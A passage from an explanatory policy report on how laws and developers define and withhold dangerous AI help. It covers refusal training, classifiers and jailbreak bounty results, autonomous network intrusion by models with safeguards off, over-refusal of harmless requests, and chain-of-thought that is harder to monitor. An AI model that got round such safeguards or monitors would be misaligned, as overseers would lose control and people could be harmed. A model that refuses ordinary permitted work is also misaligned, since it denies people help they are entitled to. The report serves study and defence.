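The second reading fits the text better. The word "form" would be nearly redundant if only the underlying facts mattered, and "a source" suggests a single one. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection read the clause in much the same way when it described information "in substantially the same form as a publicly available source". The exclusion also covers only "information", whereas the danger named in SB 53 is "assistance". A model that looks at a photograph of a failed experiment and explains what went wrong is giving help that was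 not in any library. Still, neither text defines "substantially similar", and courts often read a singular noun as including the plural. A developer would therefore have an argument, though a weak one, for leaving the twelve-step answer out of its safety framework. Legislators could settle the matter by adding that a compilation, correction or explanation counts as public only if a public source already contains substantially the same one.

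That amendment would not help with the new damage that AI can do by applying old knowledge quickly. The NCSC saw "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks from September 2026. Martin reports that the agency also noted that attackers were exploiting no new weaknesses and that their tools gave them "no new capability". AI had made the attacks faster, cheaper and more numerous.

### How much the answer adds

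Uplift concerns the effect of an answer, so it doesn't matter how many sources the facts came from. In principle, a tester can also measure it by giving the same task to two groups of similar people, one with the model and one with only the usual tools. If 10 of 50 succeed without the model and 25 of 50 succeed with it, the model has raised the success rate from 20% to 50%. A law would have to specify how large a rise is too large. To cover what the NCSC describes, it would also have to count savings of time and money, since a person who could already carry out one attack a month may be able to carry out one a day with the model.

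The usual tools keep improving, however, which can make the same help from a model less dangerous over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. It first imagines that someone jailbreaks a model that month and gets it to find the flaw when no other tool can. This is a serious case on the company's draft scale for jailbreak severity. It then imagines that someone jailbreaks a present-day model to find the same flaw. The model behaves in essentially the same way, but every scanner now detects Log4Shell, so an attacker gains nothing and the severity drops to zero.

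This moving baseline is sensible for a company deciding which jailbreak to fix first, but it would make a law awkward to comply with and enforce. An answer that was illegal in December could become legal in March because a competitor had released a new tool, and a court hearing the case two years later would have to reconstruct which tools existed on the day. The baseline can also move quickly. In 2025, open-weight models trailed the frontier by 6 to 10 months on cyber tests by the UK government's AI Security Institute. The institute later found smaller gaps but cautioned that they might not hold for the newest frontier models. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports the institute's estimate, as of February 2026, that the length of cyber task a frontier model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a human expert would need,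 was doubling every 4.7 months, or growing almost sixfold a year. Three months earlier, the institute had estimated a doubling time of 8 months, or less than threefold growth a year. Newer models have since improved faster than both estimates.

Whether information counts as dangerous also depends on whether answers from other AI models are taken into account. Anthropic compares its model with several baselines, including "other widely available models", so a careless release by one developer lowers the standard for the others. Under the public-availability clauses in the FRONTIER Act and SB 53, information isn't public just because another foundation model would reveal it. This removes the incentive to wait for a reckless competitor to lower the standard. But an answer could then count as dangerous even when anyone can get it from a free model, and refusing to give it would achieve little.

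A legislator could instead fix the baseline at a past date, as OpenAI does when it compares its models' help with biological and chemical weapons against the tools of 2021. The threshold would then stay the same, but the rule would still treat information as dangerous after it became easy to get. If the baseline were the tools of November 2021, telling a network administrator about Log4Shell would still count as large uplift today, even though the administrator's own scanner reports it.

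### A network with no planted way in

A test published on 1 December 2026 gives an idea of how much a model can now add. The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes attacks by three OpenAI models on a *cyber range*, a simulated network built for practice. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of the institute's easier ranges, a small and weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The new range, Zero Energy, has stronger security controls and, unlike the earlier one, no route that its builders deliberately left open. Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, adds that the range took five months to design, build and secure, and that the NCSC reviewed the design.

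GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help, and GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. According to Constantin, GPT-6.2 Astra's median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. Its fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Both Astra models also formed hypotheses, ran experiments, and built or repaired their own tools, which the institute had not seen in its ranges before. The institute considers the results consistent with OpenAI's "Critical" rating for both models. OpenAI gives that rating to a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human intervention, or carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal.

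The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result shows what someone might do with a jailbroken or stolen model rather than what a subscriber can do. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A real company with alert defenders would presumably be harder to break into. Even so, the progress since April is very large.

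The result is a problem for any rule about *information*, because an agent that does the hacking itself may tell its user nothing. The exclusion for publicly available information would then not apply, and a topic rule that covers only answers would miss the attack. A rule based on uplift works better, because it can count a completed attack as help. But the same run is also a very cheap penetration test. A hospital would have good reason to buy one for $168, and a rule that simply forbade the capability would prevent that.

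### Five requests

The table applies the four definitions to five requests, on the assumption that the list of topics consists of hacking and biological weapons.

| Request | Topic | Intent | Public availability | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A student asks how a computer worm of the 1980s spread | Withhold | Answer | Answer | Answer |
| A programmer asks for undiscovered flaws in a program she maintains | Withhold | Answer | Withhold | Withhold while no other tool can find them |
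| A hired tester asks for code that exploits a flaw published last week | Withhold | Answer, if the developer can confirm the contract | Withhold, unless similar code is public | Withhold until other tools can do the same |
| A stranger asks for a single plan, drawn from scattered papers, for growing a dangerous virus | Withhold | Unknown | Answer if the test applies fact by fact; withhold if it applies to the whole plan | Withhold, if the plan helps more than a search engine would |
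| A thief asks for a polite email that gets staff to confirm their passwords | Answer, since nothing in it is technical | Withhold, if the thief gives himself away | Answer | Answer |

These are hard cases, and plenty of requests would get the same result in every column. The programmer's is the most troubling of the five. She most needs to hear about a flaw that nobody else has found, but such a flaw is also the most useful to an attacker. Under the tests of public availability and uplift, the developer would withhold it from her because it is new. Under the intent test, she would get it, but only if the developer can tell that the program is hers. The virus plan is easier because few people have a good reason to ask for one, so a topic rule that refuses them all does little harm.

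### How Anthropic combines the four

When Anthropic put its model Claude Fable 5 back into service in 2026, it published the categories that the model's cyber classifiers use. Anthropic sorts requests into four groups, according to how much they offer attackers compared with defenders:

- *Prohibited use* includes ransomware, other malware, and sabotage of physical systems such as power and water. The classifiers are meant to block all of it.
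- *High-risk dual use* includes penetration testing, exploit development, and finding flaws that other widely available models would not easily find. Anthropic expects to block this as well, until it has better ways to limit access to people it can trust.
- *Low-risk dual use* includes scanning publicly accessible systems and finding flaws that other tools can already find. The classifiers let many of these requests through but still block a large share as a safety margin.
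- *Benign use* includes secure coding, debugging, installing patches, and questions about historical vulnerabilities. The classifiers are not meant to block any of it, so a refusal here is probably a false positive.

This scheme uses all four definitions. The prohibited group is a list of topics. In the high-risk group, Anthropic says legitimate work differs from harm in who is doing it and with what authorisation, which is a test of intent. Anthropic can't yet apply that test reliably, so it blocks the whole group. Uplift determines whether a request to find flaws is high-risk or low-risk. The benign group includes security practices described in textbooks or on Wikipedia, which is close to a test of public availability.

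Under this scheme, the student would get an answer about the worm and the hired tester would get a refusal. The programmer's result would depend on whether other models could find the same flaws. These classifiers don't cover the thief's email or the virus plan. Anthropic leaves fraud that doesn't involve malware to other safeguards, and the virus plan has nothing to do with computers.

Combining the tests doesn't remove the conflict between attackers' and defenders' needs. Anthropic acknowledges that defenders regularly use some of the techniques it prohibits, such as evading detection, but says it blocks them because the potential harm is so high. That choice hurts defenders, who are already at a disadvantage. In *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, Martin (2026) reports a warning from the NCSC's David Chismon that defenders can't yet use AI as freely as attackers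 can.

A legislature could borrow Anthropic's categories, but it would struggle to keep them current. Anthropic expects to add and remove items as it learns from real use, and it can do so without anyone's approval. The Wassenaar members, by contrast, took four years to narrow their controls on intrusion software. A statute could instead adopt only the underlying principle, that a model should withhold what helps attackers much more than defenders. It would need less frequent revision, but someone would still have to decide which requests the principle covers.

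## How do developers withhold dangerous information, and how well does it work?

A developer can keep dangerous information out of its model, train the model not to share it, filter the model's inputs and outputs, watch for customers who repeatedly ask for such information, or reserve the riskiest abilities for people it has vetted. Anthropic and OpenAI both combine several of these methods because each one fails in different circumstances.

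### Removing the knowledge

A model can't explain a subject well if its training data didn't cover it. In *data filtering*, the developer removes documents on a dangerous subject from the pre-training text before training starts. A keyword search, which takes little compute, first flags documents that contain suspicious words. A classifier then checks the flagged documents, because a word like "virus" also appears in advice on fixing computers.

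In the 2025 study *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained several models of 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some of them on text without material related to biological threats. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and did as well as the unfiltered ones on unrelated subjects. They also resisted later attempts to teach them the missing material, for more than ten times as long as models whose safeguards were added after pre-training. But they could still use dangerous information supplied to them, for instance through a search tool, so an agent with a web browser can look up some of what the filter removed.

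These models were small by frontier standards. The UK AI Security Institute's December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the evidence for filtering early and says it is unclear how targeted and effective the method can be in practice. Filtering probably suits biology better than hacking, because the literature on growing dangerous viruses is fairly narrow, whereas a model that writes good software can work out for itself how software breaks. Filtering also has to happen before pre-training, so a mistake in the filter is expensive to correct.

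*Unlearning* is meant to achieve the same result in a model that has already been trained. The developer trains the model further so that it does badly on questions about the dangerous subject but as well as before on everything else. This costs much less than training a new model. However, a model doesn't store each fact in one place where a developer could delete it. When a model fails a test on the subject, it may have lost the knowledge or only stopped displaying it. If a little retraining brings the knowledge back, it was probably still there.

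### Training a model to refuse

In refusal training, the developer rewards the model during post-training for declining harmful requests and helping with harmless ones. The finished model needs no extra computing power to refuse. But the dangerous knowledge remains in the model, so a jailbreak can bring it out.

OpenAI has made large gains with this method. It ran a fixed set of jailbreak prompts against its models with all other safeguards switched off (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% of the prompts in the most severe biology category, and GPT-6 Astra refused 98.2%. On hacking, the refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5%. The comparison favours Astra because OpenAI's automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half of the prompts came from an attacker whose output OpenAI had kept out of Astra's training, so Astra hadn't simply memorised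 those.

Astra also became slightly worse at recognising harmless questions. On a separate biology test, its score for handling severe requests safely rose from 0.943 to 0.998, while its score for not refusing harmless ones fell from 0.989 to 0.978. If the second score is the share of harmless requests that Astra didn't refuse, wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%.

### Classifiers on requests and answers

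A classifier is a separate check, so a prompt that fools the model doesn't necessarily fool the classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic builds them. Staff write a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden categories in ordinary language. For example, "explaining high-school chemistry" is permitted and "purifying restricted chemicals" is forbidden. A language model then writes many example requests and answers for each category, and software translates, rephrases and disguises them. The classifier learns from these examples to tell permitted content from forbidden content. To change the rules, Anthropic edits the list and retrains the classifier.

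In the 2025 design, one classifier checks the request. Another checks the answer as the model writes it, continually estimating how likely the whole answer is to be harmful. If the estimate passes a set threshold, the system stops the answer, even mid-sentence.

To test a prototype, Anthropic invited 405 people to look for a universal jailbreak and offered up to $15,000 for one. About 183 actively took part, spending an estimated 4,720 hours in total. They tried to get answers to ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of their 113 reports contained a jailbreak that got all ten answered with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give, but nine of the reports had one that got more than six answered at that level.

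The result was impressive, but the prototype also refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Anthropic's chat site, which made it unsellable. The researchers then built a more lenient version that covered only chemical weapons. It refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary requests and raised computing costs by 23.7%. It blocked over 95% of a set of computer-generated jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% for the same model without classifiers. The thousands of hours of human testing were done on the prototype, not on this version.

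A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reported attacks on a more usable system of the 2025 type. Attackers found 13 high-risk jailbreaks, meaning ones that got useful answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Four of these worked on all eight questions and took an average of 27 hours each to find.

The successor checks each answer together with the request that prompted it, in two stages to save money. The first stage is a *probe*, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. In the researchers' worked example, a probe needs about 377,000 operations for each *token* (a word or part of a word), while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a full classifier, and the system then uses a weighted average of the two scores to decide whether to block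 the exchange.

| System | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Attempts by testers | High-risk jailbreaks found | Share of real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.073% |
| Single classifier for request and answer together | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier first, larger one second | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.036% |
| Final system, with probe | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.050% |

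Cost fell sharply, but the gain in security is less certain because testers found so few jailbreaks. At the 2025 design's rate, they would have found on average between three and four high-risk jailbreaks in 198,000 attempts, and would have found one or none about 12% of the time by luck. In an estimated 1,736 hours, nobody found a jailbreak for the final system that worked on all eight questions. But experts outside the bounty programme did find universal jailbreaks for the version in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

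Cunningham and colleagues also compare the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the earlier paper's 0.38%. Most of that drop didn't come from the new design, since their own version of the old design had a refusal rate of only 0.073%.

All of these results concern weapons of mass destruction. Hacking, with its many legitimate users, is harder to filter.

### A million harmless requests

Suppose a model receives a billion requests, of which 1,000 are malicious, and a classifier blocks 99% of the malicious requests and 0.1% of the harmless ones. It would stop 990 malicious requests and miss 10, but it would also block about a million harmless ones. Only about one in a thousand blocked requests would be malicious.

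This is the *base-rate problem*. Even an accurate test produces mostly false alarms when what it tests for is very rare, so a developer can't treat a blocked request as proof of bad intent. If each blocked request came from a different person and the developer banned them all, it would ban about a thousand innocent customers for every malicious one.

A classifier gives each request a score, and the developer chooses the score at which the classifier blocks a request. Lowering that threshold blocks more malicious requests but also more harmless ones. The middle row below shows the classifier just described, and the other two rows show what might happen if the developer moved its threshold. The rates are invented.

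| Setting | Malicious requests caught | Harmless requests blocked | Malicious requests missed | Number of harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 90% | 0.01% | 100 | 100,000 |
| Middle | 99% | 0.1% | 10 | 1 million |
| Strict | 99.9% | 1% | 1 | 10 million |

Moving from lenient to middle stops 90 more malicious requests and blocks 900,000 more harmless ones, or 10,000 harmless requests for each malicious one. Moving from middle to strict stops only 9 more malicious requests and blocks another 9 million harmless ones, or a million for each. Real classifiers tend to follow the same pattern, because the last few malicious requests look the most like ordinary work.

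Whether the strict setting is worth annoying 9 million customers depends on what the nine requests would have led to. It is worth it if one of them might have helped start a pandemic, but not if the worst outcome was a vandalised website.

### The safety margin

Developers who use a *safety margin* deliberately block some requests that are probably harmless so that fewer harmful ones get through. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), a request has to look very clearly safe to avoid triggering the company's cyber classifiers, and the company made this margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

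The margin also limits the damage from a jailbreak. A minor jailbreak may get a user slightly past the point where the classifier starts blocking, but the work just past that point is mostly harmless, such as finding simple flaws. The user would need a stronger jailbreak to get the help that Anthropic most wants to withhold. Anthropic classified the jailbreaks reported for Fable 5 by the end of June 2026 as minor, but others disputed how serious they were.

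After the government's order that month, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported bypass in over 99% of cases. The company acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes this as a general pattern in which defenders often have to overcorrect to stay safe against powerful new attacks, and so flag benign requests as well.

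When Fable 5 blocks a request, it passes it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, so the customer gets a weaker answer instead of none. The safeguards have still been a nuisance for security professionals, the people Anthropic most wants to help. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains such professionals, told CSO that Fable 5 had diverted his routine work on investigating and detecting attacks to the older model. The safeguards can also affect people outside security. *The Cage Is in the Table Now* (paddo, 2026) cites Anthropic's comparison of Fable 5.1 with Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights and fewer safeguards. Fable scored 5.1 points lower on a coding benchmark because its cyber safeguards interfered with tasks unrelated to hacking.

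Anthropic has since reduced some of these drawbacks. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 the company cut Fable 5's biology blocks by about 85% but continued to bar dual-use work in fields such as virology and toxicology. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic chose a wider cyber margin but reported fewer false positives than Fable 5 had at launch. A better classifier can achieve both, but Anthropic's definition of false positives may also have lowered the count. It includes only uses that the classifier "is not intended to block", and Anthropic may intend to block part of the margin.

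### What happens if the law counts only misses?

Suppose a law fines a developer $1 million for every malicious request its model answers, and nothing for the harmless requests it refuses. The developer would pay $10 million at the middle setting in the table and $1 million at the strict setting. The strict setting would save it $9 million but block another 9 million harmless requests, so the developer would be better off choosing it as long as each wrongful refusal costs less than $1 in lost business.

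The refusals may cost customers far more than that. If a refusal wastes $5 of the average customer's time, the change costs customers $45 million and saves the developer $9 million in fines. The customers' loss affects the developer's accounts only if some of them leave. A hospital also has no claim under this law if it repairs a flaw a week late because the model wouldn't discuss it.

Competition discourages developers from refusing harmless requests. Anthropic loosened its biology classifiers though no law required it to, presumably because it was losing business. But the larger the fine for failing to block dangerous information, the less competition matters by comparison, and if the fine is large enough, the safest course for a developer is to refuse the whole subject. A legislator who wants to avoid this has to give refusals of harmless requests some weight in the law, for instance by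 requiring developers to measure and publish both how often they refuse harmless requests and how often they fail to block dangerous ones.

### Watching the account

The base-rate example treats every request as separate, but a determined attacker tries again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of getting past the classifier, 100 attempts give the attacker a 63% chance of at least one success. If the developer closes the account after ten attempts, the chance is less than 10%. (In practice the attempts aren't independent, since attackers learn from their failures, and they can open new accounts.)

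Account monitoring also makes false positives easier to tolerate. A single blocked request is weak evidence of misuse, but twenty in an afternoon, each slightly different from the last, are much stronger evidence. When an account passes a risk threshold, OpenAI may send it for deeper automated review and sometimes human review. The company can then ask the user to apply for trusted access, or restrict or close the account. It has also trained Astra with a second, stricter set of refusals that rules out most dual-use hacking help, and it can switch this on for accounts that look risky.

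Monitoring can also catch a dangerous project that someone has split into harmless-looking parts. A classifier that sees only one part is unlikely to flag it, and the pattern shows up only when the developer reviews the account's activity over days or weeks. The pattern is much harder to detect if the person spreads the parts across several accounts or several companies' models.

A developer has to keep records to look back over weeks of activity. Anthropic keeps all traffic to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days, according to puresource-news, and says it uses the data only to identify attacks and reduce false positives, not for training. Some business customers don't want an AI company to store their data at all, and OpenAI promises some of them zero data retention. OpenAI also monitors its agents for actions that go beyond what the user asked for, but when it hasn't kept the data, it can't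 always explain in detail why it stopped a conversation. When nothing links requests to one another, the monitor also can't reconstruct what an agent has been doing or pause it automatically. A law that required account monitoring would therefore also have to settle how long developers may keep their customers' conversations.

### Access for people the developer has checked

Developers use verified access to try to apply the intent test from the previous section. They check who a customer is and what the customer needs, then relax some safeguards for that customer only.

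In April 2026, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too dangerous for general release. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a blog post, reports that the project grew from a dozen founding partners, including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft, to 150 organisations in more than 15 countries by June. Anthropic now sells one underlying model under two names, Fable and Mythos. Fable has strong safeguards and is open to everyone. Organisations that do security or biomedical work can apply for Mythos through two verification programmes, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

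OpenAI's equivalent is Trusted Access for Cyber, which also accepts individuals who verify their identity. Its members can use a setting called Daybreak Blue if they turn on extra security for their accounts. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company planned to offer Astra's advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers first and through Daybreak Blue later.

Astra will do much more under the Daybreak Blue setting than under standard safeguards. Its completion rate rose from 2.4% to 92% on OpenAI's test tasks that asked for proof-of-concept code, and from 7.4% to 76.9% on authorised mock attacks. It still fully completed only 3.5% of a set of arbitrary cyber requests, which OpenAI takes as a sign that the setting doesn't unlock everything. The hired tester whom Fable 5 would turn away could do most of the job using Astra with Daybreak Blue, if OpenAI had approved the tester's application.

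Under verified access, someone who steals a trusted customer's login, or works for that customer, no longer needs a jailbreak to get much of this help. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it plans for, and it continues to monitor approved users. Glasswing has already had this kind of problem. According to *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key*, members of an online chat group got into Mythos Preview without permission, partly through a contractor's access.

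### How long does a break-in take?

Outside testers usually attack the whole system at once. The UK AI Security Institute has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested, and the forbidden answers these jailbreaks produced were about as accurate as those of a similar model with no safeguards. In some cases, its experts now need much more time to find one. For two leading models released six months apart, finding a universal jailbreak for biological misuse took 10 minutes with the earlier model and more than 7 hours with the later one.

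That comparison covers only two systems and one of the best-defended subjects. The institute found that basic jailbreaks anyone could look up still worked on some other recent models, and that safeguards were often much easier to get past for requests outside biology. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, differences in capability accounted for only about 10% of the variation in how well models resisted attacks. The institute concludes that the effort a company puts into its defences matters most, and a law could influence that effort.

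The institute also tested the launch version of Fable 5. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that the testers needed a few hours to develop a jailbreak for single questions about finding and exploiting software flaws, and about two days to extend it to an agent carrying out several steps. They didn't get the model to complete a long attack from start to finish. The institute cautioned that it had little time and had to adapt its methods, so these figures can't be compared with those for other models, including the system that took 7 hours to break.

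For Astra, OpenAI gave four private testing companies more information about its safeguards than an ordinary customer has, and none found a jailbreak that met its severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated searches did find some that got the model to help write exploits. The company then added protections against them, which it is still testing.

A safeguard that takes an expert seven hours to break will stop most amateurs, but not a well-funded criminal group or an intelligence service. The UK AI Security Institute defends strong safeguards mainly as a way to gain time. They delay when a dangerous ability becomes cheap and widely available, and defenders can meanwhile use the same ability to repair their systems. The delay may be short, since open-weight models are only months behind the most advanced models.

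## Why can nobody guarantee what a model will refuse?

Each refusal rate in the previous section depends on which prompts the testers tried. A legislator might want a firmer assurance, for example that a model will never explain how to grow a dangerous virus. No developer can give that assurance today, partly because of how models are built and partly because some users will look for prompts that the model fails to refuse.

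### No line of code to inspect

A programmer writes down what an ordinary program should do. If a bank's software has to block transfers above €10,000, someone has typed a line that compares the amount with 10,000. An inspector can find that line and check that no transfer bypasses it.

No line of code in a language model determines what it refuses. Post-training only adjusts the weights until refusals become likely. The Astral Codex Ten essay *The Story So Far* describes models as "grown, not built". Each refusal results from arithmetic involving a great many weights, so an inspector could read every weight and still not know what the model refuses. At one weight a second, reading a small model with 6.9 billion weights would take about 219 years.

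The developer doesn't know exactly what rule the model has learned. Suppose it rewards a model for declining 10,000 questions about toxins. The model may have learned to decline whenever its help would be dangerous, as the developer wanted. It may instead have learned to decline when certain chemicals come up, or when a request resembles the training examples. These rules give the same results on the 10,000 questions and differ only on questions the developer didn't ask. Developers also usually let a model choose among likely next words partly at random, so it can refuse a request once and answer the same request the next time.

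Some of the system around the model is ordinary code. An inspector could confirm that every request passes through a classifier and that the system blocks any request that scores above, say, 0.8. But the classifier is itself a trained model, so the inspector can't tell from reading it what score a new request will get.

### What the tools can read

A developer can see every weight in its model and every *activation*, a number the model computes while handling a request. *Interpretability* research tries to turn those numbers into an explanation. According to the *Transformer Circuits Thread*, the home page for Anthropic's interpretability research, "nobody really knows how [models] work internally".

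Interpretability researchers originally hoped to take a network apart into understandable components and describe how they interact. Two of the leading teams have since turned to narrower goals. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced that Google DeepMind's team had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems directly. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, where the team now favours work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but tools that translate internal activity into text have done better. Anthropic already runs monitors based on these tools, though Lindsey doesn't consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

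One such tool, the *Jacobian lens*, shows which concepts a model represents partway through its calculation. If a model works out which currency people use in the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, the lens might show "France" even though the model never writes the word. To build the lens, researchers measure how small changes in the activations would change the model's output, and average the results over many positions in many texts. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version sorts the activations into clusters, mostly discards the clusters that give poor readings, and filters out spurious words. It finds the model's unwritten intermediate steps more reliably than the original.

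A developer could use a reading like this to notice that a model is representing a pathogen internally while it writes about something else. Predicting how the model will respond to every future request is much harder. When a reading finds nothing, there may be nothing to find or the lens may have missed it, and researchers built the improved lens because the first one missed things. An inspector also can't establish that a model is safe by checking each part separately. Winer (2026), in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, points out that no single neuron can be deceptive, because deception depends on how the components interact. Barez (2026), in *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control*, adds that current methods rarely connect understanding to action, so a developer that finds the cause of a bad answer may not know how to correct it.

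The need for such tools is growing. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read this *chain of thought* for signs of trouble. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. If these trends continue, developers will have to rely more on reading activations, even if the tools for doing so aren't ready.

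### Three thousand clean tests

If nobody can confirm compliance by inspecting a model's internals, a tester can check its answers instead. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to a fraction *p* of the requests of a certain kind. The chance that it passes all of *n* independent tests is (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* is 0.1% and *n* is 3,000, that chance is about 5%. So a tester who sees 3,000 clean results can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. In general, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* clean results is about 3/*n*.

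| Clean tests in a row | Failure rate is below (95% confidence) | Failures this still allows in 10 million such requests |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1,000 |
| 30 million | 0.00001% | 1 |

The true number of failures may be far lower, or zero, but the tests can't establish that. A developer can afford a great many tests with short questions, but testing agents is more expensive. The median cost of GPT-6.2 Astra's successful attacks on the Zero Energy network was $168. At that price, 3,000 runs would cost about half a million dollars, and 30 million would cost about $5 billion.

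The calculation also assumes that the requests in the test resemble those the model will receive later, as a sample of voters resembles the electorate. This assumption matters more than the cost. It is fair for customers who run into a failure by accident, but false for an attacker, who looks for the requests that the sample left out.

Suppose one phrasing in a billion gets past a model's safeguards. A tester who tries 3,000 phrasings at random has about a three-in-a-million chance of finding one that works. An attacker can do better by using each failed attempt to decide what to try next. Once he finds a phrasing that works, he can use it for every request until the developer notices, so the safeguards fail on close to 100% of his requests. If he posts the phrasing on a forum, they also fail more often for everyone who reads the post, even though the model hasn't changed.

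Developers therefore also pay people to attack their models. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on Anthropic's newest classifier design without finding a universal jailbreak. The same arithmetic puts the rate of discovery below about one per 580 hours, but only for people with the same skills and tools as those testers. Attack tests measure how much effort a jailbreak takes from a certain group of people, so they don't give a failure rate that a regulator could multiply by the number of users.

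### Could a perfect filter exist?

Better filters will make attacks harder, but there are mathematical reasons to doubt that they will ever stop every attack. *LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) studied filters that judge a text by its meaning, which is the kind that a rule against dangerous help requires.

Glukhov and colleagues begin with Rice's theorem, a classic result in computer science. No procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether it has a behaviour that some programs have and others lack, such as deleting the user's files. So no filter can always tell whether the code that a model writes is harmful. The theorem assumes a computer with unlimited memory, and they acknowledge that it doesn't strictly apply to real machines. Still, makers of antivirus software have struggled with the practical version of this problem for decades.

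Their second result covers answers of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer in any form the user specifies, that the user may know how to reverse the rewriting when the filter doesn't, and that the filter must treat a disguised forbidden answer as forbidden. Any text, even a soup recipe, might then be a forbidden answer in disguise, so the filter must permit either every possible answer or none.

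This result concerns the worst case, so a filter could still work well most of the time. Real models make mistakes when they follow complicated instructions, although access to other software can help them avoid those mistakes. A developer can also abandon the third assumption and block whatever its filter can't interpret, though this produces more false positives. The proof concerns a filter that sees only the answer, whereas Anthropic's recent classifiers check the answer together with the request. This helps somewhat, but a request can itself contain a program, which brings back the first problem. A small separate classifier may also fail to understand requests that the model it guards can understand. Anthropic's probe, which reads the model's own activations, partly avoids this.

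A developer could guarantee what a model will refuse by restricting it to answers that someone has approved in advance. A museum chatbot that picks from 200 prepared replies will never explain how to grow a virus, but it also can't help anyone write software. Glukhov and colleagues conclude that filtering is a security problem, which calls for access controls and user monitoring as well as better classifiers. Developers have since adopted both access controls and monitoring.

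### A proof needs something to prove

Engineers can prove that certain programs work correctly for every possible input, which testing cannot show. They first write a *specification*, a precise statement of what the program must do. For a program that sorts a list, the specification is only that the output contains the same items as the input, in ascending order. A computer can then check a proof that the code always meets the specification.

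Nobody has a specification like that for "harmful help". Most possible definitions of dangerous information depend on facts outside the text, such as who is asking. Engineers could prove narrower statements, for example that the server never sends an answer that skipped the classifier, or that a model's output never contains any word on a fixed list. But the classifier can still misjudge an answer, and a dangerous answer can avoid every word on the list.

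The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is working on a more ambitious mathematical approach. It wants to calculate from a model's weights how often the model would do something catastrophic, without having to observe a catastrophe in a test. The reason, according to Winer, who works there, is that good results on 100 random inputs should never be taken to mean good results on average. This approach also faces the specification problem, because one of the missing pieces he lists is "something to align to", a mathematically well-defined function that scores how good an output is, even if computing it would be slow and impractical.

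ARC's central conjecture is that for any computation with random inputs, some method that examines the computation's structure can estimate its average output at least as well as random sampling. The group has an algorithm that beats sampling on a simple type of neural network, on average across random weights. A trained model's weights are far from random, so ARC would also need to detect the structure training adds.

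The group had also hoped that such a method could always do strictly better than sampling. With *n* samples, the squared error of an average shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + ... grows without limit. ARC conjectured that there is always a method whose squared errors add up to a finite total. *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* (Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues, 2026) reports methods that achieve this for several mathematical structures, but also a counterexample, found by an internal OpenAI model, that disproves the general claim. The counterexample does not disprove the original, weaker conjecture. Even if ARC's whole programme succeeded, a regulator would still receive an estimated probability of failure, and developers would train the model until that estimate was acceptably small.

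### When the model recognises the test

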